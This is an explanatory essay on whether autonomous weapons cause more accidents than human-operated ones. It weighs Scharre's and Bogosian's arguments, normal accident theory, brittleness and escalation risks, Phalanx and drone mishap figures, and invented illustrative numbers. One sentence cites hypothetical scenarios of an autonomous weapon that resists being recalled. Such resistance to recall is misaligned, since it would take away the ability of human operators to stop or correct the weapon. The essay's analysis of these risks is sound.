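# Are autonomous weapons more accident-prone than human-operated ones, and do centralised standards make them safer?

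## What is being compared

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further action by anyone. Armed forces have owned a few kinds for years. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found that most were defensive: air defences, systems that shield vehicles from incoming rockets, and robotic sentry guns. Diplomats have argued at the United Nations for more than a decade over whether to restrict such weapons. Part of that argument is about whether they cause more or fewer accidents and unlawful attacks than weapons that people operate, and whether common design standards and central control make them safer than a force in which many people decide separately. The answers depend heavily on what one counts and what one compares it with.

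### Who picks the target

A weapon is autonomous because of what it does, not how it looks, as the Turkish news channel Anews explained in November 2026. An autonomous weapon can start an attack based on its own sensor readings, so the person who switched it on may not know which target it will hit, or when, or where. It need not contain any artificial intelligence. With a human-operated weapon, a person decides on every attack, either on the spot or by remote control. A drone that a pilot steers and fires from a distant control room is therefore human-operated.

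The most widely borrowed definition of autonomous weapons comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the American forces. It covers any weapon system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The 2012 version said "human operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the deletion changes little, because the new text defines an operator as a person. By 2023 the 2012 wording had spread through the international debate, which had no agreed definition of its own, according to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) complained in July 2026 that people still can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered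 an update of the US directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS.

The useful distinctions concern how much of the choice a person leaves to the machine. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre's 2016 study for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, describes three arrangements.

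In semi-autonomous operation, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen or approved, so most such weapons also count as human-operated in the sense above. Scharre's example is the HARM, a missile that homes in on enemy radars. It needs no guidance after launch, but it flies for only about four and a half minutes and its seeker covers only a narrow patch of ground, so a crew has to fire it at a radar they already know or suspect is there.

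A supervised autonomous weapon attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it. One example is Phalanx, the automatic gun that defends warships against incoming missiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that crews generally let such defences fire by themselves only when an attack leaves people too little time to respond.

When a weapon operates fully autonomously, nobody can intervene. The Harpy, for example, is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Its crew chooses the area, where it can search for radars for more than two and a half hours and select one to attack on its own.

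The HARM and the Harpy could carry the same seeker and targeting software, yet the first is classed as semi-autonomous and the second as autonomous. Under the US Department of Defense's definition, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a particular model of tank does not, so a weapon programmed to attack any tank of that model is autonomous. Homing missiles count as semi-autonomous partly because crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker activates. The classification therefore depends partly on how people behave, and after a careless launch a "semi-autonomous" missile can end up selecting its own target. Some weapons also have both modes. An accident record that gives only the weapon's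 name may therefore not establish which kind of weapon had the accident.

Practice may be shifting as well. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, reports that a revised American targeting doctrine describes a future change from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. If those actions come to include attacks, this would be a move from semi-autonomous to supervised operation. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

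Whether an autonomous weapon is "safer" depends on what it is compared with. Scharre compares autonomous weapons with equivalent semi-autonomous ones, which isolates the effect of removing a person's approval. Comparing an autonomous weapon with a platoon of frightened young soldiers with rifles changes the sensors, firepower, tactics and temperament all at once. An autonomous weapon could easily be safer than the platoon but less safe than its semi-autonomous equivalent.

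### Three kinds of harm

The word "accident" is too broad. A mishap is damage, injury or loss that involves a military vehicle or weapon and is not caused by enemy action, such as when a drone's engine fails and the drone falls on a barn. An unintended engagement is an attack that harms people or objects the operators did not mean to attack, such as when a loitering munition misidentifies a civilian airport's radar as an air-defence radar and dives into it. Fratricide, the killing of one's own or allied forces by mistake, is one type of unintended engagement. Wrongdoing is deliberate unlawful harm, such as when an officer deliberately sends the same munition at a civilian airport, and better engineering would not fix it.

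These should be counted separately. Mishap figures can provide a lot of evidence about engines, airframes and landings but almost none about targeting. A count of unintended engagements can leave out wrongdoing entirely, because the US Department of Defense defines such engagements by reference to what commanders or operators intended. The strike in the example went exactly as the officer ordered, so it would not be counted.

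Some events fall into more than one category. A gun that turns on its own crew during a peacetime exercise has produced both a mishap and an unintended engagement, so adding the totals for the two categories would count it twice. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, take feasible precautions and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, but it does not forbid every attack in which civilians die. Civilian deaths that a commander foresaw and lawfully accepted fall into none of the categories, because they are not mishaps, errors or crimes, so the number of civilians killed cannot be used as a count of mistakes.

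The official definition of an unintended engagement has changed. The 2012 directive, which Scharre quotes, counted an engagement only if the use of force resulted in damage. The 2023 text drops that condition, so, read literally, it includes a shot at the wrong aircraft even if the shot misses. Two tallies made a decade apart might therefore differ only because the definition changed.

A failure, by contrast, is a cause that may or may not lead to harm. The US Department of Defense includes human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations among the sources of failure. Many failed weapons do not fire. The department adds that minimising failures does not mean reducing risk to the lowest possible level by never engaging targets.

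### Rates, exposure and risk

A rate is the number of events divided by a measure of exposure, which is the amount of activity in which the event could have happened, such as attacks, flying hours or days on deployment. The choice of measure can decide which weapon looks safer. Suppose, for illustration, that the HARM and the Harpy each hit the wrong radar once in every hundred launches. Their rates per launch are equal, but per hour in the air the Harpy looks more than thirty times safer if it flies its full two and a half hours, because its errors are divided by many more hours. Yet the longer flight also gives it more chances to find something it should not hit.

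Now take two weapons over one year of an imaginary war.

| Invented figures | Human-operated weapon | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Unintended engagements per 1,000 attacks | 20 | 10 |
| Unintended engagements in the year | 20 | 50 |
| Military targets destroyed | 800 | 1,500 |
| Unintended engagements per 1,000 targets destroyed | 25 | 33 |

The autonomous weapon causes half as many unintended engagements per attack, but two and a half times as many in total, because the force uses it five times as often. At these rates, it causes more harm in total once the force uses it more than twice as often. It also causes more unintended engagements per target destroyed, since a larger share of its attacks achieve nothing. Heavier use is a plausible assumption, as Boulanin and Verbruggen list lower operating costs and greater persistence and reach among the reasons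 militaries want autonomy.

Whether the autonomous weapon is worse depends on what would have happened without it. If the force would have carried out all 5,000 attacks anyway with the human-operated weapon, it would have made 100 mistakes, and the autonomous weapon has prevented half of them. If 4,000 of the attacks took place only because the new weapon made them cheap, it has added 30 mistakes. A critic and a defender of autonomous weapons could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about how many of the attacks would have happened anyway.

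Mistakes also differ in size. Scharre treats risk as a combination of the probability that a weapon departs from its operators' intentions and the consequences if it does. As a rough formula,

expected harm = number of attacks × probability of a mistake per attack × average harm per mistake.

At the error rates in the table, 1,000 attacks with each weapon would produce 20 mistakes with the human-operated weapon and 10 with the autonomous one. A mistake with the human-operated weapon might kill two people on average, and a mistake with the autonomous weapon five, because it goes on attacking for a while before anyone can stop it. If so, the human-operated weapon would kill 20 × 2 = 40 people by mistake, and the autonomous weapon 10 × 5 = 50. The autonomous weapon would be more dangerous despite equal use and half as many mistakes, because it has greater damage potential, which is the harm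 a failing weapon can do before a person is able to stop it.

An average can also mislead. A weapon that kills 50 people by mistake every year and a weapon that kills 500 in a single accident each decade have the same expected harm, but the second goes most of the decade without an accident.

### Standards, control and separate decisions

"Centralised" can describe either standards or control. A centralised standard is one set of design, testing or approval requirements that binds every unit of a weapon type, or every force under one authority. The American directive, for example, requires the services to test their weapons under realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt, and reserves the approval of many autonomous weapons to senior officials. Centralised control is the power of a few people to set or change how all units of a weapon behave, such as a team's ability to send new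 targeting software to every drone in a fleet overnight.

Standards and central control can exist without each other. A rule about the length of a grenade's fuse applies to every grenade, but nobody at headquarters can alter a grenade once a soldier has it. A manufacturer might be able to reprogram a whole fleet without having to meet any standard. Some standards require that central control be possible. Before the American forces field an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, for instance, the reviewers must verify that its makers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

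The alternative to both is a force in which many people decide separately. They may have the same training, manual and rules of engagement (orders on when they may use force), but each person has to apply those rules, and some will be tired or angry when they do. Standards can apply to either kind of force. The US Department of Defense applies its directive to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, and any safety gained from good testing is available to both. Standards are a reason to prefer autonomous weapons only if they have a stronger effect on machines than on people. That is plausible, since fatigue does not affect software, but it needs separate evidence.

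### The claim under examination

Kyle Bogosian, writing online as kbog, concluded in a 2019 review of the benefits and dangers of lethal autonomous weapons that they are "more likely to be safer because of centralized standards and control". One of his arguments was that militaries have their own reasons to avoid careless weapons. He was more tentative about specific effects. He thought accidental casualties might go up or down, and expected the weapons to behave only a little more ethically than soldiers.

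Scharre concluded in 2016 that autonomous weapons carry a qualitatively different degree of risk from equivalent semi-autonomous ones. He reasoned that a failing autonomous weapon could do far more damage before anyone intervened, even if it failed less often than a weapon under human control.

Bogosian and Scharre disagree less directly than it seems. Bogosian compares autonomous weapons with human soldiers, and his idea of safety covers unethical conduct as well as accidents. Scharre compares them with semi-autonomous weapons and leaves law and ethics aside. If an autonomous weapon made half as many mistakes as soldiers do, but each mistake was much worse, Bogosian could be right about frequency and Scharre about consequences.

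Evidence that autonomous weapons are safer would not be enough to support Bogosian's claim that centralisation is the reason. They might be safer for other reasons, such as better sensors, or commanders who use them only on the open sea, where there are few civilians to hit. A low accident rate would then be evidence that those weapons are safe in those places, but not that standards or central control made them safe.

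## Why autonomous weapons might have more accidents, or fewer

Much of the argument about whether autonomous weapons are safe is theoretical. Scharre mainly considers what happens after a weapon starts to fail, while Bogosian considers which weapons armies would accept.

### The damage a failing weapon can do

A person who supervises a machine often can't prevent its first mistake, but may be able to prevent the next one. This is why Scharre focuses on damage potential, which depends partly on how hazardous the task is. A weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets radars. Damage potential also depends on how long it takes a person to correct a failure, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how large an area it can reach.

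With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person can refuse further attacks after one bad strike. With a supervised weapon, the person has to notice the failure, understand it and get a command through in time. Scharre compares supervising a very fast weapon to sitting in a self-driving car in dense highway traffic, where the driver has a steering wheel to grab but only the illusion of control. A fully autonomous weapon can keep attacking the wrong things until it runs out of ammunition.

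He illustrates this with four radar-hunting weapons that could share the same software. The HARM and the Harpy can each be used only once. The other two are hypothetical drones that return to base. The semi-autonomous one would find a radar, send its controller a picture of the target and its surroundings, and fire only with approval. The autonomous one would attack one radar after another without approval, and might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours and roam over thousands of miles.

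If the software starts to mistake civilian radars for enemy ones, the HARM has little chance of finding one because it searches only briefly. The Harpy searches for much longer, and its crew may be unable to call it back, but it can attack only once. The semi-autonomous drone needs human approval before every shot, while the autonomous drone can keep firing at civilian radars without it.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Each weapon flies 1,000 missions, 10 of them with faulty software. The HARM comes across a wrong target on one of those 10, while the other three weapons, which search more widely, each find wrong targets on eight. Each drone carries six missiles. The semi-autonomous drone's controller notices the fault and stops the attacks before the first strike half the time, and after the first strike the other half.

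| Invented figures | Missions with faulty software | Missions on which it finds a wrong target | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Harpy | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Semi-autonomous drone | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Autonomous drone | 10 | 8 | 48 |

The software fails equally often in all four weapons, but the number of wrong strikes ranges from 1 to 48. To do no more harm than the semi-autonomous drone, the autonomous drone would need software that fails one-twelfth as often. Scharre doesn't estimate how much less often autonomous weapons might fail.

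The result depends on the controller paying attention and on how much ammunition the drone carries. If the controller approves whatever appears on the screen, an extreme case of automation bias, the semi-autonomous drone also makes 48 wrong strikes. With one missile instead of six, the autonomous drone makes 8, so designers can reduce damage potential without giving up autonomy. The figures are for separate missions, but many copies of the same weapon could fail at once.

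Autonomy may also make the first mistake more likely. Someone who fires a HARM can consider a particular radar and what is next to it, but someone who launches a Harpy can consider only the general area. A radar on a hospital roof might stop someone from firing a HARM, but someone launching a Harpy might never know about it.

### Accidents that nobody planned for

According to sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, published in 1984, serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts interact in ways that the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly causes another, leaving little chance for anyone to step in.

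The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In Scharre's account, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve they needed closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown it. Then a relief valve stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this happened in 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Each fault was minor, but nobody had anticipated the combination.

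*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that autonomous weapons are likely to be both complex and tightly coupled. Software alone could make them complex. Scharre cites studies that found 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code across the industry, and 0.1 to 0.5 after the most rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even the best rates would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Many may never cause a problem, but engineers can't find all the ones that could, because they can't test every combination of conditions.

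Normal accident theory predicts that accidents with autonomous weapons will be rare, impossible to forecast accurately, and certain to happen with enough use. Even a weapon with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft it encounters would attack about 200 of them in a campaign with two million such encounters.

The prediction that an accident is "inevitable over a long enough period" is hard to refute, because any run of safe years can be called too short. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, report the counterargument that inevitability doesn't matter in practice if the accident would take longer to happen than the system will be in use. The theory also applies to crewed jets and semi-autonomous missiles, which are full of software too. Williams and Yampolskiy think autonomous weapons make normal accidents more dangerous because the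 potential harm is greater, not because they fail in new ways.

Autonomy does change how tightly a system is coupled, meaning how quickly one error can lead to the next. Scharre compares a person who approves each attack to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast, because both put a pause between one error and the next. UNIDIR is less confident about adding people as a safeguard, because extra safeguards make a system more complicated and can encourage operators to take more risks, and because a supervisor who can't tell what the machine is doing may not be able to correct it.

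### Organisations with few accidents

Some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. Researchers developed high-reliability theory to explain how. UNIDIR's examples include aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres. These organisations put safety first, train constantly, worry about small failures and let the people closest to a problem respond to it.

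The US Navy's submarine force is one of the best military examples. According to congressional testimony that Scharre quotes, it lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. After losing the *Thresher* in 1963, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme covering design, materials, construction and testing. Over the next 40 years it lost one submarine, the *Scorpion*, which the programme had not certified. Submarines improved in other ways after 1915, so SUBSAFE may not account for all of this large drop.

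High-reliability theory predicts that a force could operate autonomous weapons with few accidents if it managed them as carefully as the US Navy manages its submarines. Scharre doubts that many forces would. He considers it effectively impossible to apply such rigorous standards to all autonomous weapons across many military communities and countries. He notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones.

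UNIDIR also cautions that a culture of reliability depends on people noticing when something is wrong, and the operators of an autonomous weapon may have little to observe. Commanders have goals other than safety. They might order radio silence to surprise the enemy, which would prevent an operator from shutting down a faulty weapon, or prefer weapons that behave less predictably because those are harder to counter.

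The two theories also disagree about centralisation. Perrow thought complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, while tightly coupled systems need central authority, and that an organisation can't have both. Williams and Yampolskiy describe the high-reliability approach, in which organisations centralise policy and culture but leave decisions to the people on the spot. That approach supports Bogosian's view that common standards make weapons safer, but gives less support to his view about central control. Autonomous weapons remove one source of error by following their procedures every time, but they also remove the people on the spot.

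A few safe years with an autonomous weapon would not guarantee that the next few would be safe. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "practical drift", in which staff gradually abandon written procedures as years without accidents make them complacent. This may cause no accidents until an emergency in which the procedures matter.

### Brittleness

Autonomous systems can be brittle, meaning that they perform very well in the conditions their designers expected but fail abruptly in others. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had not revealed the problem, even though the line's location was well known.

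Software that learns from examples has a similar weakness, because the war may stop resembling those examples. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, point out that a change of military uniforms could make combatants harder for such software to recognise. They also describe invented scenarios of more dramatic failures, such as a weapon that resists being recalled. UNIDIR asks how designers could ensure that a weapon allowed to attack any unidentified moving vehicle would recognise that the situation had changed when an ambulance or a bus full of civilians appeared.

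People can sometimes cope with surprises like these. In April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E was guiding a missile towards the coordinates of a supposed Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the missile's camera became clearer, and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field. A weapon that simply flew to its coordinates would have kept going. But we can't infer from one case how often crews make bad decisions.

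Brittleness can make test results misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an autonomous weapon makes a mistake in 0.5% of attacks in expected conditions and 50% of attacks in unexpected ones, while a human crew makes mistakes in 2% and 5% respectively. If 1% of attacks happen in unexpected conditions, the machine makes about 10 mistakes per 1,000 attacks and the crew about 20. But if the enemy learns to create those conditions and they account for 10% of attacks, the machine makes about 55 mistakes and the crew about 23. Enemies do look for weaknesses, which is one reason safety records from civilian technology may not carry over to war.

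More capable software can handle a wider range of conditions, and software has improved a great deal since Scharre wrote in 2016. But he worries that more capable systems are also more complex, so operators find it harder to predict where the systems will fail.

### Would armies refuse to buy unsafe weapons?

Bogosian argues that armies' own interests will keep the worst autonomous weapons off the battlefield, because an army will not adopt a weapon that can't tell its own soldiers from the enemy's. A machine that can distinguish friendly uniforms from enemy uniforms as well as a person can should also be able to distinguish enemy uniforms from civilian clothes, so a weapon that met the army's standard would also be safe enough for nearby civilians.

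The first step is plausible up to a point, because a weapon that fails unpredictably is usually a bad weapon. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, also thought that risk-averse government bureaucracies were unlikely to lead in adopting machine learning, particularly for high-risk uses such as nuclear operations.

However, an army can protect its soldiers from a weapon that doesn't recognise them by keeping them out of its way. Armies have used landmines for well over a century, and although a mine can't tell a soldier from a child, the army that lays it can record where it is and warn its own troops. Likewise, a crew can send a Harpy to an area with no friendly radars. Neither precaution protects civilians in those places.

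Even a weapon that recognises friendly forces may rely on cues that civilians don't provide. Military aircraft carry equipment that identifies them to friendly radars. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds over bases, automatically creates a no-fire zone around friendly aircraft. These methods work because the army knows about its own forces and can equip them to cooperate, but it can't do the same for civilians such as a farmer in a truck.

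Bogosian's argument works best when fighters wear uniforms, because the same camera could look at friends, enemies and civilians. But many fighters don't wear uniforms, and the law protects some people who do, such as soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. To spare them, a weapon has to recognise what people are doing as well as what they are wearing. The argument's second step is more convincing for weapons that attack only tanks or warships, which are rarely civilian, though these weapons could still harm civilians near the target.

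Not every army will wait until a weapon is competent. Scharre notes that weaker states, or states that fear for their survival, may reasonably accept greater risks. Horowitz and colleagues similarly argue that the more a country fears losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, the more attractive risky autonomous systems may appear. A government that expects to lose a war might well accept some friendly fire from a weapon it thinks could save it.

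Armies can also be wrong about how safe a weapon is. When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, among engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. NASA lost another shuttle fewer than 100 missions later. If the managers of a weapons programme are as optimistic as NASA's were, they could adopt a dangerous weapon believing that it is safe.

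Bogosian acknowledges that a machine might be better at winning battles but worse at sparing civilians, though he doubts it, because common sense is useful in fighting too. He also says that professional armies have military reasons to limit civilian casualties, and that armies that care less about civilians have the most to gain from replacing undisciplined soldiers with controllable machines. That may be true, but an army that cares little about civilians also has little reason to reject a weapon for killing them. His argument implies that armies have a strong reason to avoid weapons that kill their own soldiers, but a weaker reason, shared by fewer armies, to avoid weapons that kill civilians.

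### Starting a war by accident

A single mistake could do far more harm than the deaths it directly causes if it starts or widens a war. The Harpy can't be recovered, so launching one amounts to a decision to attack. A reusable autonomous drone could patrol during a crisis, before anyone has decided to fight. It might then correctly identify an enemy radar and destroy it while its own government was trying to avoid a war.

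Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state does something it didn't intend, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts deliberately without realising it is crossing an adversary's red line. Autonomous weapons could cause either. A drone might fire because of a software fault, or it might follow its instructions perfectly and attack something its owners didn't know the enemy considered off limits.

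Scharre's main worry is speed. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. Researchers disagree about the causes, but automated trading programs at least made the crash worse. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too quickly. In war, no outside authority can impose such a halt, so rival weapons that respond to each other could produce what Scharre calls a "flash war" before people have time to intervene.

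A person can slow the response to a false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack. He thought that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction instead. The system had in fact mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missiles. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

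There is little evidence about how likely a flash war is. Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident, although unintended escalation has happened. They also think that automation, used well, could give leaders more time to decide in a crisis. But past crises may not be a good guide to confrontations between autonomous weapons, because they mostly involved people who could hesitate.

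Bogosian replies that such incidents would be easier to settle if fewer people were present, because a government can pay for a machine it destroyed by mistake but can't adequately compensate another country for dead soldiers. He compares brief fights between machines to flash crashes, which often don't lead to recessions. He also thinks fast-reacting weapons would discourage surprise attacks.

This seems right if two drones shoot each other down over an empty sea. But an autonomous weapon could also hit a crewed aircraft or a radar station with people inside, and the government responsible might then struggle to persuade its rival that the attack was a mistake. Scharre notes that during the 1983 alarm, Soviet leaders could have called Washington to ask whether the missiles were real, but they would have learned nothing from an American denial, because the Americans would have denied a real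 attack too. Governments might also take more risks with machines because losing them matters so little, and war games are one way to test that. Bogosian himself concluded that autonomous weapons would probably make escalation worse, but by less than their critics fear.

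## Accident rates: what has been counted, and how much counting is needed

The obvious way to settle the argument would be to compare how often an autonomous weapon and a human-operated weapon with the same job attack the wrong target. No such pair of rates seems to be public for any weapon. Fratricide and civilian deaths have been tallied for human forces, but no matching tally exists for an autonomous weapon.

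Fatal accidents attract attention, so the number of accidents sometimes becomes public. Calculating a rate also requires the number of attacks, or the number of days a weapon spent in automatic mode, and outsiders rarely learn either. Most of the available figures cover things that are easier to count, such as crew deaths, crashed aircraft and successful landings.

### Bogosian's estimate for the Phalanx gun

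Bogosian used crew deaths to argue that the Phalanx ship gun has probably reduced accidental deaths. He counted two people killed in Phalanx accidents. To estimate how many people would have died without it, he looked at four American ships that carried the gun and had fatal incidents. An Iraqi aircraft hit the *Stark* with missiles in 1987, suicide bombers attacked the *Cole* in 2000, and the *Fitzgerald* and the *John S. McCain* each collided with a merchant ship in 2017. In total, 71 of about 1,000 crew members died.

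The ships had nine Phalanx guns between them. Bogosian supposed that the Navy would have needed 18 manual turrets to replace them, with 36 extra gunners. If the gunners had died at the same rate as everyone else on board, the expected number of extra deaths would have been

36 × 71/1,000 ≈ 2.6.

He gives this as 2.5, which is slightly more than the two people Phalanx killed.

Choosing only ships on which people died is reasonable here, even though it looks like cherry-picking. Extra gunners on a ship where nobody died would probably have survived too, so they would not have raised the death toll.

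The main problem is that the calculation measures the benefit of having fewer people aboard when a ship suffers a disaster, not how often the gun makes mistakes. Any machine that replaced 36 sailors would show the same benefit, whatever its function. That benefit belongs in an overall judgement about automation, but it isn't evidence that Phalanx chooses targets well.

The calculation also assumes that the manual guns would never have killed anyone by mistake. Gunners misfire and sometimes shoot at the wrong aircraft, so this assumption makes Phalanx look worse than it should. Bogosian also assumes that manual guns would be less effective, so they might have stopped fewer missiles.

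Other assumptions favour Phalanx. Enemy attacks killed 54 of the 71 sailors, 37 on the *Stark* and 17 on the *Cole*. Only the 17 deaths in the two collisions resulted from mishaps. If we count only those, the expected number of extra deaths falls to 36 × 17/1,000 ≈ 0.6, well below two. Bogosian's own method would give 1.3 if one gunner could have worked each turret, and zero if the Navy had given the job to sailors already on board.

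Even with perfect inputs, the counts would be too small to separate the two figures. If the true average for Phalanx were 2.5 deaths over the period, there would still be a 54% chance of seeing two or fewer under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare, independent events. Using the conventional 95% confidence interval, a count of two is compatible with any true average from about 0.2 to 7.2. Phalanx might therefore have been about ten times safer than the manual guns or nearly three times as dangerous. The figure of 2.5 is also uncertain, because it comes from four incidents, one of which caused more than half of the deaths.

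### Crashes per flying hour

The best data on accident rates are for American military aircraft. The services count Class A mishaps, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* defines as those that kill or permanently disable someone, destroy an aircraft or cost at least $2.5 million. They usually report the rate per 100,000 flying hours.

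These rates can't show whether autonomous weapons have more accidents than human-operated ones, because the Reaper, the Air Force's main armed drone, is also human-operated. They compare drones flown by pilots on the ground with aircraft flown by pilots in the cockpit, and the aircraft differ in many other ways.

The Air Force's figures for fiscal 2023, first published in Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024), show how much the results depend on which accidents one counts. Class B accidents are one level less severe than Class A.

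| Mishaps per 100,000 flying hours, fiscal 2023 | Crewed aircraft | Uncrewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 1.18 | 2.91 |
| Class B | 1.95 | 0.23 |
| Both (added here) | 3.13 | 3.14 |

Drones had about two and a half times as many Class A mishaps per hour as crewed aircraft, but only about an eighth as many Class B mishaps. The combined rates were almost identical. The closeness is probably a coincidence, but it suggests that drones had serious accidents about as often as crewed aircraft, and that those accidents were worse, at least for the aircraft. Six of the ten aircraft the Air Force lost that year were Reapers. A Reaper has one engine and nobody on board to help get it home, so a fault that would damage a crewed aircraft may destroy a drone. The Air Force may also take fewer risks with crewed aircraft.

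Many of the causes have nothing to do with whether a person or a computer is in control, and fixing them would make either kind of weapon safer. The Air Force has lost 12 Reapers to non-combat accidents since 2021, according to Task & Purpose, some through mechanical failures and others through pilots' mistakes. One crashed after its propeller fell off over the Mediterranean. *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025) traces the crash to a ring with a history of excessive wear.

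More recent figures are less useful for this comparison. The US Navy had 14 Class A aviation mishaps between the start of the 2026 fiscal year and 25 August 2026, a rate of 2.12 per 100,000 hours, up from 1.63 at the same point a year earlier (Naval Safety Command, 2026). Nine of these were in-flight mishaps involving crewed aircraft, a rate of 1.36. The command gives no separate rate for drones, and one wouldn't mean much, because subtracting the crewed mishaps from the total leaves only seven involving drones in almost 11 years: three in 2021, two in 2026 and one each in 2018 and 2020. The Air Force had 11 Class A mishaps by late May 2026, its lowest rate this decade according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, which used preliminary data.

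Accident rates can also change a lot without any change in how autonomous the aircraft are. Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, the Class A rate across the American military rose by 55%, according to PBS News' *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025). The number of Class A mishaps then fell from 54 in 2024 to 39 in 2025. If the services flew the same number of hours in both years and the underlying risk stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. If a force had introduced an autonomous aircraft at the start of 2025, its supporters could have credited it with the fall.

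Mishap rates also leave out much of what happens in war. In April 2025, an F/A-18 fighter fell off the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* as the ship turned hard to avoid a Houthi missile. The Navy counted it as a combat loss, so it didn't appear in the mishap figures, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight*. This rule has good reasons behind it, but it means the rates mostly describe how aircraft perform when nobody is attacking them.

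### Landing by hand and by computer

The Predator and the Gray Eagle offer a closer comparison between people and automation. The Gray Eagle, which the Army originally called the Sky Warrior, is the Army's version of the Predator, and General Atomics made both. Air Force pilots landed the Predator by remote control, while the Army let a computer land the Gray Eagle.

Landing a Predator by hand was difficult. In Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009), the commander of an Air Force wing in Afghanistan said that pilots had to fly it with keystrokes and a very narrow view. He compared the aircraft at the end of a mission, with most of its fuel burned, to a paper aeroplane. By March 2009, the Air Force had lost 65 of its 195 Predators in Class A mishaps. The Pentagon attributed 36% of these losses to human error. John Young, the outgoing head of Pentagon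 acquisition, criticised the Air Force for having pilots land the aircraft when the Army let software do it.

However, only 15% of the accidents happened during landing. If that share applies to the 65 aircraft the Air Force lost, a perfect automatic landing system would have saved about 10 of them. A marketing director at General Atomics told FlightGlobal that most aircraft mishaps happen during take-off or landing. That may be true of aircraft in general, but for these Predators it would require more than twice as many accidents on take-off as on landing.

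Less is known about how often automatic landings go wrong. By September 2013, the Gray Eagle had made 20,000 successful automatic launches and recoveries, according to a company announcement in Unmanned Systems Technology (2013). That count leaves out failures, so it doesn't give a success rate. An executive at AAI, which makes a smaller Army drone called the Shadow, told Route Fifty that it had flown more than 100,000 missions with automatic landing, and that he remembered very few landing incidents caused by the system. He was in a good position to know, but his company was also selling the drone. No landing-accident rate for the Gray Eagle seems to be public, so we can't say how much safer its landings are than the Predator's.

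FlightGlobal reports that the Air Force changed its mind and adopted automatic landing for the Reaper. This may be the best evidence that automatic landing works, since the Air Force had years of its own accident records to look at, but it may also have wanted to save on crews and fly in worse weather.

The Shadow drone lands itself, but people are still involved in the rest of the flight. Human error accounted for 17% of its mishaps in fiscal 2016 to 2018 and 40% in 2019 to 2021, according to the U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*. The rate of Class B and C mishaps nearly doubled over roughly the same period, so crews were probably making several times as many costly errors per flying hour. They may have been out of practice at the tasks they still performed, as the fleet's annual flying fell from about 77,000 hours in 2017 to 31,000 in 2021.

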